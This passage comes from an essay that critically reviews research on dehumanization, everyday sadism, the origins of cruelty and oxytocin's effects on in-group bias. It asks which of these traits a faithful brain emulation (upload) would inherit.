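Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accused Over of attacking "an unrecognizable straw man". They argued that psychologists have claimed only that people see some humans as lesser humans than others, never that people mistake outsiders for actual animals. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, agreed that her challenges were mostly aimed at an exaggerated version of the theory, but thought her suggestions for research raised questions the field needed to answer.

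If dehumanization is a matter of degree, beloved dogs and swindling worms are no longer counterexamples to the hypothesis, because someone can think a group is cunning and still deny that it has depth. This reply doesn't help the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who thinks perpetrators conceive of their victims as subhuman creatures. He now argues that they see victims as both human and subhuman, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem uncanny and horrifying. Over (2020), in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, answers that people don't find cartoon animals horrifying, although they are also half human.

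More generally, she worries that the theory has become too flexible to test. Its defenders allow that people sometimes dehumanize outsiders, sometimes their own group and sometimes themselves, and that harm only sometimes follows. She asked them to specify what result would prove them wrong.

*Dehumanization after all* is the best direct reply to Enock's experiments. It reused their materials, but each participant rated how human every trait was as well as how typical it was of each group. According to Vaes and colleagues, the relationship between the two ratings showed dehumanization of the out-group, beyond prejudice. This method is an improvement because the researchers no longer decide for participants what counts as human. But people may also regard whatever traits their own group has as the human ones, in which case the result would reflect a flattering view of themselves more than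 their view of outsiders.

In a study of children aged three to six, all of them liked an out-group less than their own group, but only those who understood that other people can hold false beliefs rated the out-group as less human. If dehumanization were only dislike, it should have appeared as early as the dislike did. Other results with children conflict. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* (2025) reports that children dehumanize classmates who don't behave as boys or girls are supposed to, whereas *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence of subtler forms of dehumanization.

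The critics have cast serious doubt on the evidence from questionnaires about emotions and traits. The Ascent scale is harder to dismiss, because people do place their enemies near the apes when researchers give them that option. Some of them may just be insulting a group they hate.

### A broken thumb for two million dollars

The two sides may partly be describing different kinds of violence. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, distinguish between harm people do to get something and harm they think the victim deserves. They predicted that dehumanization would make the first kind easier and have no effect on the second, since a victim without a mind can't deserve punishment or understand it. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as crediting someone with less ability to think, feel and have emotions such as love or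 hatred, so calling someone a pig doesn't count.

The first studies were surveys of Americans. The less of a mind participants saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of sweatshops and animal experiments ($r = -0.39$). Their approval of execution and killing in war was unrelated to how much of a mind they saw in murderers and enemy soldiers ($r = -0.01$). The first figure is a little hard to interpret because half of the victims were animals. A second survey avoided this problem by asking all participants about drone strikes on people. Participants who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians as a side effect ($r = -0.34$), but there was no significant relationship among those asked about strikes on terrorists.

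In an experiment that followed, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, and rated their willingness to do it from 1 to 7. Some imagined that they would earn $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read only that the stranger was a man, and the other half read that he was called John, was 29 with brown hair and brown eyes, and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure.

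When money was the motive, the description of John's inner life made people less willing to hurt him, with an average of 3.90 instead of 4.64. When he was a recruiter for prostitution, it made almost no difference (4.13 with the description and 4.04 without). Over cites this research as showing that thinking about a target's mind increases moral violence, but a difference of 0.09 is too small to support that. At most, it shows that the description didn't protect John when he was a recruiter.

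Even that conclusion needs some caution. Showing that the description matters more for one motive than for the other requires comparing the two effects directly, and the difference between them fell short of the usual standard of significance ($p = 0.086$). The description also gave John a name and a face, which might arouse sympathy without changing anyone's view of his mind. Finally, the thumb injury was hypothetical.

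Two further experiments tested the reverse: how imagining harm changes people's view of the victim. Participants pictured pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil and enjoyed making others suffer. Those who imagined doing it for money then saw less of a mind in him than people who hadn't imagined harming him, but those who imagined punishing him did not. When the stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, people who imagined punishing him saw more of a mind in him. The direct comparisons in these two experiments were significant, so together they are stronger evidence than the broken-thumb experiment.

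Other research seems to contradict Rai. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013), people who felt more anger, disgust and contempt at offenders also dehumanized them more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* (2025) reports that observers rated wrongdoers as less evolved the more harmful or degrading their behaviour was. The conflict probably comes from different definitions of dehumanization. Angry people who call a murderer an animal still believe that he planned the murder and will feel the punishment, so by Rai's narrow definition they haven't dehumanized him.

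### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

All of this evidence comes from people who weren't killing anyone. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) studied Nazi propaganda. They collected the passages about Jews from English translations of 140 pieces published between 1927 and 1945, then used a computer to count "experience" words, which concern feelings and sensations (such as "hurt" and "enjoy"), and "agency" words, which concern thought and intention (such as "plan" and "think").

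If people need to forget that their victims feel before they can kill them, experience words should have become rarer as the Holocaust approached. The researchers dated its start to July 1941 and fitted the equation

$$y_t = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 E_t + b_3 T_t + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the percentage of such words in month $t$, $E_t$ is 0 before July 1941 and 1 from then on, $T_t$ counts the months since that date, and $e_t$ is random variation. So $b_1$ is the trend before the killing began, $b_2$ is any sudden jump when it did, and $b_3$ is the change in the trend afterwards.

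Experience words did become rarer before July 1941 ($b_1 = -0.004$), falling by six or seven in every thousand words over nearly fourteen years. But they became more common in passages from the same documents that weren't about Jews, so the decline wasn't a general change in how Nazis wrote.

In the passages about Jews, agency words showed no clear trend before July 1941 and then jumped by about five per thousand words ($b_2 = 0.47$). Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had begun to demonize Jews as cunning and evil, perhaps to reassure the executioners or because the war was going badly. But agency words jumped almost as much in the passages about other subjects ($b_2 = 0.45$), so the jump alone is weak evidence of how the Nazis portrayed Jews. The particular words are better evidence. "Plans", "evil", "hatred" and "sadistic" became more frequent in the passages about Jews,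 while "love" and "honor" became less frequent.

Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the gaps were worst before the Holocaust, the period that matters most for the theory. A word count also can't show whether readers believed what they read. Within these limits, the study fits a sequence in which propagandists first stopped mentioning that Jews had feelings and later insisted that Jews had wicked intentions.

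### Indifference and anger

Both kinds of message could contribute to a genocide. Rai and colleagues suggest that the Nazis' comparison of Jews to rats may have done less to fuel the hatred of Nazi officials than to reduce the sympathy of the German public. The officials wanted to punish an enemy, but the genocide only required the public not to intervene.

People can be cruel for at least two reasons besides enjoying it. Indifferent people harm others because they give the victims' suffering little weight compared with what they stand to gain. Angry people do it because the victims seem to deserve it, and they want the victims to feel it. Many perpetrators are surely indifferent at some moments and angry at others. Neither kind of cruelty requires an unusual disposition in people, so a faithful emulation could be capable of both.

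Indifference and anger have different remedies, however. Reminding people that victims have inner lives can overcome indifference. The few words about John did this when there was money to be made, but they made no difference once people believed that he preyed on women. Over warns that asking people to reflect on the humanity of a group they hate could even backfire, if it leads them to dwell on the group's supposed malice. An angry person is more likely to stop if they learn that the accusation is false, or if a law limits what anyone may do to the guilty.

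Suppose an upload has to decide whether to flood an inhabited valley to make a reservoir. If it has barely thought about the villagers, listening to them for a week might change its mind. But if it believes they sheltered the men who murdered its brother, listening closely to what they would lose may give it a reason to flood the valley.

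## How common is pleasure in others' suffering, and where does it come from?

Some people hurt others because they enjoy it, rather than out of indifference or anger. Most research on such people has been about sexual sadism, much of it among criminals. Since about 2010, psychologists have also looked for everyday sadism among students.

### Bugs in a coffee grinder

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) told psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. Each student had to choose one of four unpleasant tasks, including killing bugs in a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. Next to the grinder were three cups, each holding a live pill bug and labeled with its name: Muffin, Ike or Tootsie. Students who chose this task had to drop the bugs in, force down the cover and grind them up. A hidden barrier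 kept the bugs away from the blades.

The 71 students chose as follows:

| Task | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the bugs | 19 | 26.8% |
| Hand the bugs to the experimenter, who kills them | 19 | 26.8% |
| Clean dirty toilets | 24 | 33.8% |
| Endure pain from ice water | 9 | 12.7% |

More than half chose to kill bugs or help kill them, but this doesn't mean that half of all students like killing. The researchers deliberately offered no pleasant or neutral task, because they expected most people to pick it. A student might choose to kill bugs just to avoid cleaning toilets or enduring cold water.

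The students also filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". Those who chose to kill had the highest average sadism score. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, which would raise a one in four chance to about two in five. This estimate adjusts for the students' other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. It is very imprecise, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out gender and fear of bugs ($p = 0.10$).

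Afterwards the students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among those with high sadism scores, students who had taken part in the killing reported more pleasure than those who had chosen another task. Low scorers reported similar pleasure whether or not they had taken part. But the students had picked their own tasks, so the killing may not have caused the pleasure. Buckels and colleagues suggest that some high scorers who passed up the grinder regretted it. The ratings also don't show whether the killers enjoyed the bugs' deaths or just the strange machine.

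### Noise for a harmless opponent

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious student, supposedly in another room. In each of eight rounds, both players chose a noise level from 0 to 10, and the faster player could blast the slower one with noise at the level the faster player had chosen, for up to five seconds. The loudest blast was 90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower. The opponent always chose 0, and the game was programmed so that the participant won six rounds.

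32 of the students could blast their opponent with noise without doing any extra work. The strength of their blasts correlated with sadism ($r = 0.57$), psychopathy (0.62) and narcissism (0.39). Students who scored high on sadism also tended to choose louder blasts once they had seen that the opponent wouldn't fight back.

The other 39 had to earn each blast by counting how often a certain letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text. The number of times they did the task correlated at 0.40 with sadism and 0.22 with psychopathy. Buckels and colleagues concluded that sadists were the only people with dark personalities who would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

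This is the most important claim in the paper, but the evidence for it is weak. A gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance in such a small group. When the researchers analysed all the traits together with gender, the result for sadism was not statistically significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.08$, or 0.14 without gender). The degrees of freedom they report imply that this analysis included only about 27 of the 39 students.

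Both experiments compare people who score higher on sadism with people who score lower, so they can't show how many people are sadists. A burst of noise is also much less severe than torture.

### Pleasure, then a worse mood

Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, ran eight studies with 2,255 people, about sixteen times as many as in the two earlier experiments combined. Participants with higher sadism scores were more aggressive both to people who had provoked them and to people who hadn't, even after the researchers accounted for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. Sadistic participants also felt better while being aggressive, but only to the extent that they thought the victim was suffering. This is better evidence of sadism than the bug experiment because it connects the pleasure to the victim's pain.

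Afterwards, the more sadistic participants' mood got worse. David Chester, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, compares this to a hangover and suggests that a sadist might seek another victim to relieve it, as an alcoholic might have another drink. The studies support the drop in mood, but the search for another victim is speculation. If Chester is right, letting a sadist hurt someone would make him want to do it again.

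Contempt for victims seems to work differently. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, describe an experiment in which some participants first learned to dislike bugs and others learned to like them. Those who learned to dislike bugs killed more of them but didn't enjoy it more. If people respond to human victims in the same way, propaganda that compares a minority to lice could increase the killing without making people enjoy it more.

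### Boredom

Boredom can make people cruel, at least in small ways. Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues report nine studies in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*. In some, according to Medical Xpress (2022), online volunteers could add to another participant's money or take some away, and those who felt more bored were more likely to take it away. In others, the researchers made people bored and gave them the chance to grind up worms. According to Lobbestael and colleagues' summary of these experiments, boredom affected only people who already scored high on sadism. But in the last two studies, where participants had no alternative, boredom made even people with low scores behave more sadistically.

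Pfattheicher and colleagues found that a desire for excitement and novelty accounted for the effect, so it is doubtful that the bored low scorers were sadists in the full sense. They may have wanted something to happen, and hurting someone was their only option.

In *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (2023), the same team found that pupils who were bored more often also did more sadistic things ($r = 0.36$). The correlation can't show which comes first, since pupils who enjoy hurting their classmates may well find lessons dull by comparison.

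Boredom could be a serious problem for uploads. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological person, a ten-second pause in a conversation with that person would last nearly three hours.

### Where to put the cut-off

Lobbestael and colleagues report that around 7% of students show everyday sadism, citing a 2004 conference presentation about students in Ireland. They add that the true figure may be higher because people don't like to admit to it.

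A questionnaire doesn't sort people into sadists and everyone else. It gives each person a score, and a researcher then has to decide how high a score counts as sadism. If scores followed a bell curve, the share of sadists would be

$$1 - \Phi(z),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the average score and the cut-off, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of people who score below the cut-off. A cut-off at $z = 1$ makes 16% of people sadists, $z = 1.5$ makes it 7%, and $z = 2$ makes it 2%, all from the same answers. When Buckels and colleagues describe students with "high levels" of sadism, they mean one standard deviation above the average. About one person in six would score that high on a bell curve, even in a convent. Real sadism scores are more lopsided, because most people reject most of the statements, but the choice of cut-off matters just as much.

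Estimates of how common sexual sadism is depend on how it is measured. *Assessing Sexual Sadism in Sexual Homicide Offenders Using Behavioural Dimensional Scales* applied several measures to the same 297 offenders. Clinicians had diagnosed 3.7% of them as sexual sadists, while a checklist of behaviour identified 44.4%. Raising the cut-off from four points to five reduced the checklist's figure to 28.6%.

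The range is just as wide among people who haven't killed anyone. *What's God Got to Do With It?* surveyed about 500 students and online participants, and 61.5% reported some arousal at scenarios of sexual sadism. Only 10.5% were at least as interested in sadism as in conventional sex, and 4.3% were also distressed by their interest. Many people with such interests act on them only with willing partners, so even the highest figure is weak evidence of cruelty.

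The questionnaires may also measure willingness to hurt others more than pleasure in it, and so count some people as sadistic who don't much enjoy causing harm. *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* asked people to respond to short descriptions of someone causing emotional harm. Scores on a standard everyday sadism questionnaire correlated at 0.37 with willingness to do similar harm, but at only 0.13 with pleasant feelings about it.

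People's descriptions of themselves can also differ from their behavior. Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues (2026), in *Psychopathy and Sadism*, describe a later bug-grinding experiment with 120 men in the Netherlands. Men who called themselves sadistic tended to be selfish and impulsive, but the men who crushed more bugs, and felt better and less guilty afterwards, tended to be coldhearted. Coldheartedness was not correlated with self-reported sadism ($r = -0.03$).

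Nobody has a reliable figure for how common everyday sadism is, and this uncertainty matters when choosing people to upload. A group of 20 people chosen at random has a 77% chance of including at least one sadist if 7% of people are sadists, but an 18% chance if 1% are.

### Four dark traits or one?

Psychologists often study sadism as part of the Dark Tetrad, four correlated personality traits. The other three are narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (manipulating and deceiving others to get what one wants) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy combined with impulsive and antisocial behaviour). Researchers grouped these three as the Dark Triad in 2002 and added sadism later. In two meta-analyses that Lobbestael and colleagues cite, sadism correlates at 0.58 with psychopathy, about 0.45 with Machiavellianism and about 0.27 with narcissism.

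In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all such traits have a common core, which they called $D$. Someone high in $D$ pursues their own advantage while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and has beliefs that justify this. One way to test whether sadism is anything more is to write a person's answer to a questionnaire item $i$ as

$$y_i = a_i D + b_i S + e_i,$$

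where $S$ is a separate taste for hurting people, $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the answer depends on each trait, and $e_i$ is everything else. If the answers fit just as well with every $b_i$ set to zero, sadism adds nothing to the common core. One study that Lobbestael and colleagues describe used a model much like this, with a general factor for antagonism, and found that the separate taste improved the fit. Sadism also predicts how much people enjoy trolling strangers online, even when researchers hold the other three traits constant.

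Sadism is harder to separate from psychopathy. American psychiatrists listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix to their diagnostic manual in 1987, then dropped it because it overlapped too much with antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. In 2023, Christian Blötner and Andreas Mokros found that answers to psychopathy and sadism questionnaires fit a single trait about as well as two. FORRT's *The next distinction without a difference* lists one replication of this finding, which succeeded. In another of Blötner's studies, with 1,076 students in Germany, the two traits correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98 after correction for measurement error, which makes them almost the same thing.

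Sadism and psychopathy overlap much less among criminals. Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 samples, mostly from prisons and forensic hospitals, in which the correlation was only 0.24. In a Canadian study of 60 imprisoned rapists, researchers classified seven as sadistic, and six of those seven were not psychopaths. But in another Canadian study of sex offenders, 67% of the sadists had high psychopathy scores.

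Differences in measurement probably explain much of the difference. Questionnaires for students ask about callousness to measure both sadism and psychopathy, so the two scores are bound to rise together. Clinicians who work with offenders often judge sadism from what a man did at the crime scene, and psychopathy from interviews and records of his whole life. The questionnaires therefore give little reason to think that everyday sadism is a separate trait. The best reason to think so is still Chester's finding that sadists' pleasure depends on the victim's pain, since someone who merely lacked empathy would get no pleasure from it.

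### From hunting to cruelty

The best-known evolutionary account is *Cruelty's rewards* (Nell, 2006), which proposes three stages. First, predators evolved the behaviour needed to chase and kill. Early hominids then took up hunting and came to feel intense excitement at pain, blood and death. About 1.5 million years ago, they began to use cruelty on one another because it helped them gain and keep power. Later societies developed it further as punishment, entertainment and a way of controlling people.

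Some soldiers compare killing to hunting. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* quotes one who said the excitement was "like the first time you go deer hunting". In *The Role of Positive Affect in Aggression*, Chester writes that pleasure in aggression probably evolved from ancient predatory tendencies.

Nell's article appeared with replies from other researchers, two of whom raised objections that still look strong. Ainslie (2006) argues in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy* that the euphoria of hunting or battle is different from enjoying a victim's suffering. Chester's experiments support this distinction, because their sadistic participants enjoyed themselves only if they thought the victim was suffering, whereas a wolf gets nothing extra from a deer's distress. Ainslie proposes instead that people may use cruelty to control their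 own sympathy.

Potegal (2006), in *Human cruelty is rooted in the reinforcing effects of intraspecific aggression*, argues that cruelty grew out of fighting within a species, not out of hunting as Nell proposed. Animals have fought their own kind for dominance for even longer than they have hunted, and winning such fights is rewarding in itself. On this account, a sadist is more like a bully than a hunter. This more easily explains why Buckels's high scorers turned up the volume on an opponent who wouldn't fight back. It also fits the finding that students who score high on sadism tend to be domineering.

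A taste for cruelty might also have evolved because it deterred rivals. A chief who tortures one rebel may not have to fight the next ten. Torture takes time and invites revenge, so a purely calculating chief might not carry out his threats. A chief who enjoyed torture would, and his rivals would know that. But a reputation for cruelty also drives away allies, as the fiercest Waorani raiders discovered, and deterrence doesn't explain attacks on an opponent who has already shown that he is harmless. The noise experiment doesn't refute the idea, because an evolved taste can outlast its usefulness, as our taste for sugar has. That possibility also makes the idea hard to test.

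The predation, dominance and deterrence explanations of human cruelty all lack direct evidence. Such evidence would have to show that ancestors who enjoyed others' pain left more descendants because of it. Researchers can tell from bones that someone was butchered, but not whether the killer enjoyed it. Killings by the chimpanzees at Ngogo did lead to more births, but that doesn't show whether the killers enjoyed their victims' pain.

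### The brain's reward system

Sadism may never have had a function of its own. The brain has a general reward system that responds to food, sex, winning and novelty, and cruelty might be one more thing that activates it. In *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, published by the International Society for Research on Aggression, Chester concludes that aggression feels good for the same reason that chocolate does. Chester describes scanning people's brains while they retaliated against someone who had repeatedly provoked them. The more aggressive they were, the more active their reward circuits were, and people who used the prefrontal cortex more to restrain this activity were less aggressive.

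The scans are direct evidence that revenge involves reward circuits. They can't show that the pleasure is a by-product, because a specially evolved taste for cruelty would presumably use the same circuits. The participants were also hurting someone who had wronged them, which many people enjoy without being sadists. In *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression*, Quansah and Gagnon (2023) point out that even very peaceful people can find aggression pleasant, for instance when they avenge a betrayal. They add that the field has no single framework that explains why.

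The boredom experiments fit the by-product account fairly well. If bored people will hurt a stranger for a little excitement when nothing better is available, they don't need a special instinct for cruelty.

### Learning to like it

Experience can also create a taste for violence. Researchers who interview former fighters call this appetitive aggression, which means finding violence towards others fascinating and thrilling even when it brings no other benefit. *Growing up in armed groups*, a study of child soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, says that former child soldiers describe being frightened by violence at first, then gradually coming to see it as normal, and in the end being excited by it. *Sensitive Periods for Developing a Robust Trait of Appetitive Aggression* describes a loop in which the reward of violence strengthens the taste for it, which leads to more violence.

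Women can also come to enjoy others' suffering. Researchers at first suspected that this was mainly a male trait, but *Succumbing to the Call of Violence* cites studies that found similar levels among women and men involved in armed conflicts.

According to the study of German veterans of the Second World War that quotes the deer hunter, most combatants know the feeling, and it is a biological predisposition. The first claim is plausible, though it rests on what people say about their past. The second doesn't follow from it, since the feeling could be common among soldiers because they have all been through a war.

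Interviews also can't rule out that people who already liked violence fought more and stayed longer. Armed groups forced many child soldiers to join, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. One experiment is also relevant, though it involved only bugs. In 2007, Andy Martens and his colleagues told some people to start by grinding one bug and others to start with five. Lobbestael and colleagues report that the feelings of those who started with five improved.

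This account has the most direct evidence, because it concerns living people who can describe how they changed. It doesn't explain why humans can learn to enjoy killing at all, or why some people who have never seen war are crueller than others. But it does mean that the upload of a gentle person who had never fought could later acquire a taste for violence that the brain scan didn't show.

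## Which of these traits would a faithful copy of a brain carry?

A football fan called Marco hits a rival supporter outside a stadium. Part of the explanation is that, like everybody, he has brain circuits that sort people into allies and enemies and prepare him to fight when he feels threatened. His history matters too, because he knows which scarf the enemy wears and remembers that men in that scarf once put his brother in hospital. He is also drunk and full of adrenaline, and the rival has just insulted him in front of his friends.

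How much of a trait an upload would carry depends on how much of it sits in the brain. A cruel or biased act can come from brain mechanisms all humans share, from one person's wiring and memories, from the body's chemistry at the time, and from the situation. A faithful emulation of Marco would have the shared mechanisms and his own wiring and memories. It would have no bloodstream, so its builders would have to simulate the effects of beer and adrenaline or leave them out. It would also be in a different situation, since it would not be standing outside a stadium.

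### Circuits that everyone has

People favoured their compatriots in all 42 nations that Romano and colleagues studied, which suggests that something common to human brains is involved. A behaviour can be universal without having its own brain circuit, as cooking presumably is, so a general ability to learn who one's allies are might be enough to produce favouritism. A good copy of an adult brain would include that ability and whatever the brain had learned.

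The oxytocin system is the best-studied candidate for something more specific. Oxytocin acts as a hormone in the blood and a signal in the brain, and vertebrates have had it or a closely related molecule for about 500 million years. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (Triki, Daughters and De Dreu, 2022) collects evidence that it helps many species defend their own. Wild meerkats given oxytocin spent more than twice as long on guard. Mother rats attack intruders to protect their pups, but not if researchers block the oxytocin. Finches defend their territory less fiercely when a drug blocks their oxytocin receptors, the molecules on neurons that oxytocin binds to. Male mice without these receptors were more aggressive than normal towards intruders of their own strain, so the system may also restrain attacks on familiar kinds of animal.

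Triki and colleagues expect an animal to join a fight between groups more readily if it cares about its own group, wishes the other group ill, feels threatened, or stands to gain a better reputation. They think oxytocin mostly increases care for the group and readiness to respond to a threat, and has little effect on ill will. If they are right, care and aggression depend partly on the same mechanisms, and builders who copied those mechanisms to reproduce the care would reproduce the aggression too.

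Builders might not be able to copy a person's receptors from a scan alone. An electron microscope shows the shapes of neurons and where they meet, but, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, it shows very little about which receptors are there. For mechanisms that all humans share, builders could perhaps fill the gaps with typical values measured in other brains. The upload would then have the original person's memories with an average person's receptors.

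### One person's wiring, and what twins can tell us

Much of what makes people favor their own group varies from person to person. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, distinguish between caring more about insiders' welfare and expecting insiders to behave better. A copy would have both the preferences and the expectations, because the brain stores both. The expectations would concern particular groups, so an emulation of a Dortmund fan would expect Schalke fans to behave badly, an expectation that an emulation of someone who had never heard of either club would lack.

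Errors in the copy could change this. Software that traces neurons sometimes misses connections, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that such omissions could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. Marco's emulation might be gentler than he is if it lost the memory of his brother in hospital, or more hostile if it lost the memory of the rival fan who called the ambulance.

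People often ask whether a trait like this is "genetic", as though that settled whether an upload would have it. Psychologists study the question with twins. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to genes}}{\text{total variation}} \approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}),$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins' scores. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so doubling the gap between the two correlations gives a rough estimate. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is about 40%.

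*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reviews twin research on several traits that border on in-group bias. In the largest twin study of how anxious or distant adults are in close relationships, heritability was 45% for anxiety and 39% for distance, and the upbringing that siblings share made no difference. Altruism, trust in other people and political attitudes were also substantially heritable, and altruism became more so with age. Genes therefore probably contribute to differences in how people treat strangers, but measures of trust and political leanings don't capture hostility, let alone cruelty.

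Heritability estimates are easy to misread, because a preference for one's own group could be universal and have almost no heritability, or be highly heritable and still easy to change. Genes give people two legs, for example, but when someone has fewer, the cause is usually an accident or an operation, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. Height is highly heritable in rich countries, yet people there grew much taller over the twentieth century as their diets improved.

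For an upload, heritability matters even less, since a scan copies the effects of genes, childhood, illness and chance alike. Heritability might help someone guess an upload's character from its parents, but it adds no information about a mind that is already running. In a town populated only by copies of one spiteful woman, everyone would be spiteful, yet the heritability of spite would be zero because none of the differences between the residents would be genetic.

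### Hormones and love of one's own group

An emulation has to imitate the body's chemistry, which would matter a great deal if hormones controlled how people treat outsiders. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues, who gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo.

In experiments from 2010, the men played a version of the game with a harmless and a harmful pool. According to Triki and colleagues, oxytocin led the men to give more to the harmless pool, which helped their own side, but did not change how much they gave to the harmful one.

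*Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) reports five more experiments, with a total of 280 Dutch men according to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*. Two of them timed how quickly the men linked names with pleasant and unpleasant words. According to Scientific American, oxytocin made the men faster at linking Dutch names with positive words. There was also significant evidence that it strengthened the link between Arab names and negative words, and weaker evidence that it did the same for German names. In the third experiment, men who had taken oxytocin attributed more of the uniquely human emotions to Dutch people than to Arabs. In the last two, the men considered sacrificing one person, either an insider or an outsider, to save a larger number. Across the five experiments, oxytocin increased favouritism towards the Dutch more than it increased hostility to others.

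The experiment on emotions is the only one here that bears on dehumanization, but Bunce and colleagues later criticised the kind of task it used for confusing human emotions with kind ones. The men may simply have been describing their countrymen favourably.

A later paper, *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012), tested when oxytocin makes people act against an out-group. The experiment varied whether an uncooperative out-group would mainly hurt the player or the player's teammates. Oxytocin made men less cooperative with the out-group when their teammates were vulnerable. This fits the idea that oxytocin prepares people to defend others, though the out-group would probably see a preemptive defence as aggression.

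### How far to trust the oxytocin experiments

There are good reasons to be sceptical of the oxytocin findings. Quintana (2020) examined 107 oxytocin administration studies and found that their average statistical power was 12.2%. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, so a typical experiment would have missed one about seven times out of eight.

Low power also makes positive findings less believable. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the effects researchers look for are real, that their studies have power $P$, and that 5% of tests on effects that don't exist come out positive by chance. The share of positive findings that are true is then

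$$\frac{\pi P}{\pi P + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If one in five tested ideas is right, 80% of the positive findings from studies with 80% power are true. With 12.2% power, only 38% are true, even if every researcher is scrupulous and journals publish every result.

*Oxytocin—a social peptide?* mentions that journals are reluctant to publish negative results and that researchers can try different analyses until one gives a positive result. It is also uncertain how much of the oxytocin spray reaches the brain. Oxytocin acts on many tissues outside the brain, so a change in trust might be a side effect of a change in appetite or libido.

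Most attempts to repeat these findings have tested trust, not group bias. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, a team could not reproduce its own earlier result. The University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* describes a larger study that found no general effect, but a hint of one among men who seldom trust anybody. The researchers hadn't predicted this and advised caution. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues then tested 359 such men in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They registered their plan in advance and found that oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by about 15%.

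That experiment is much better than the early ones, and it suggests that a hormone's effect can depend on the person. Giving every upload the same dose of simulated oxytocin might make a suspicious person more trusting and leave a cheerful one unchanged. But trusting an anonymous partner a little more is not the same as being more devoted to one's nation, and the 2011 experiments on ethnocentrism still need an equally careful test.

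Other results suggest that oxytocin can also improve how people respond to outsiders. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions a study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they weren't competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* looked at people's own oxytocin instead of a spray. In a game where the recipient could reject an unfair offer, people whose oxytocin had risen offered insiders \$5.24 on average and outsiders \$5.25. Everyone else offered \$5.29 and \$4.98. When recipients couldn't reject the offer, even people whose oxytocin had risen favoured insiders, giving them \$4.34 and outsiders \$3.88. People whose oxytocin rises easily may differ from others in many ways, so the hormone may not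 be what made their offers fairer.

Oxytocin's effects also appear to depend on testosterone. In *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024), 204 Israeli students played 30 rounds of a conflict game in teams of two. In each round, a player got 2 units to keep or invest. If one team had more investors than the other, both of its members received 5 units. Investing paid off for a player only if it turned a tie into a win, so a selfish player would usually want the teammate to invest instead.

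Changes in testosterone predicted how willing men, but not women, were to invest, and oxytocin greatly weakened this link in men. The difference between the sexes was large, with an odds ratio of 5.11, but the study could reliably detect only odds ratios above 6.71, and its analysis was not preregistered. Investing both helps the teammate and blocks the opponents, so we can't tell from the game which of these the men wanted.

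Body chemistry very probably affects how people treat each other, as alcohol does. The oxytocin experiments don't support the more specific claim that the hormone controls how strongly people love their own group, and nobody could use them to decide what level of it to give an upload.

### Magnets and a critic of America

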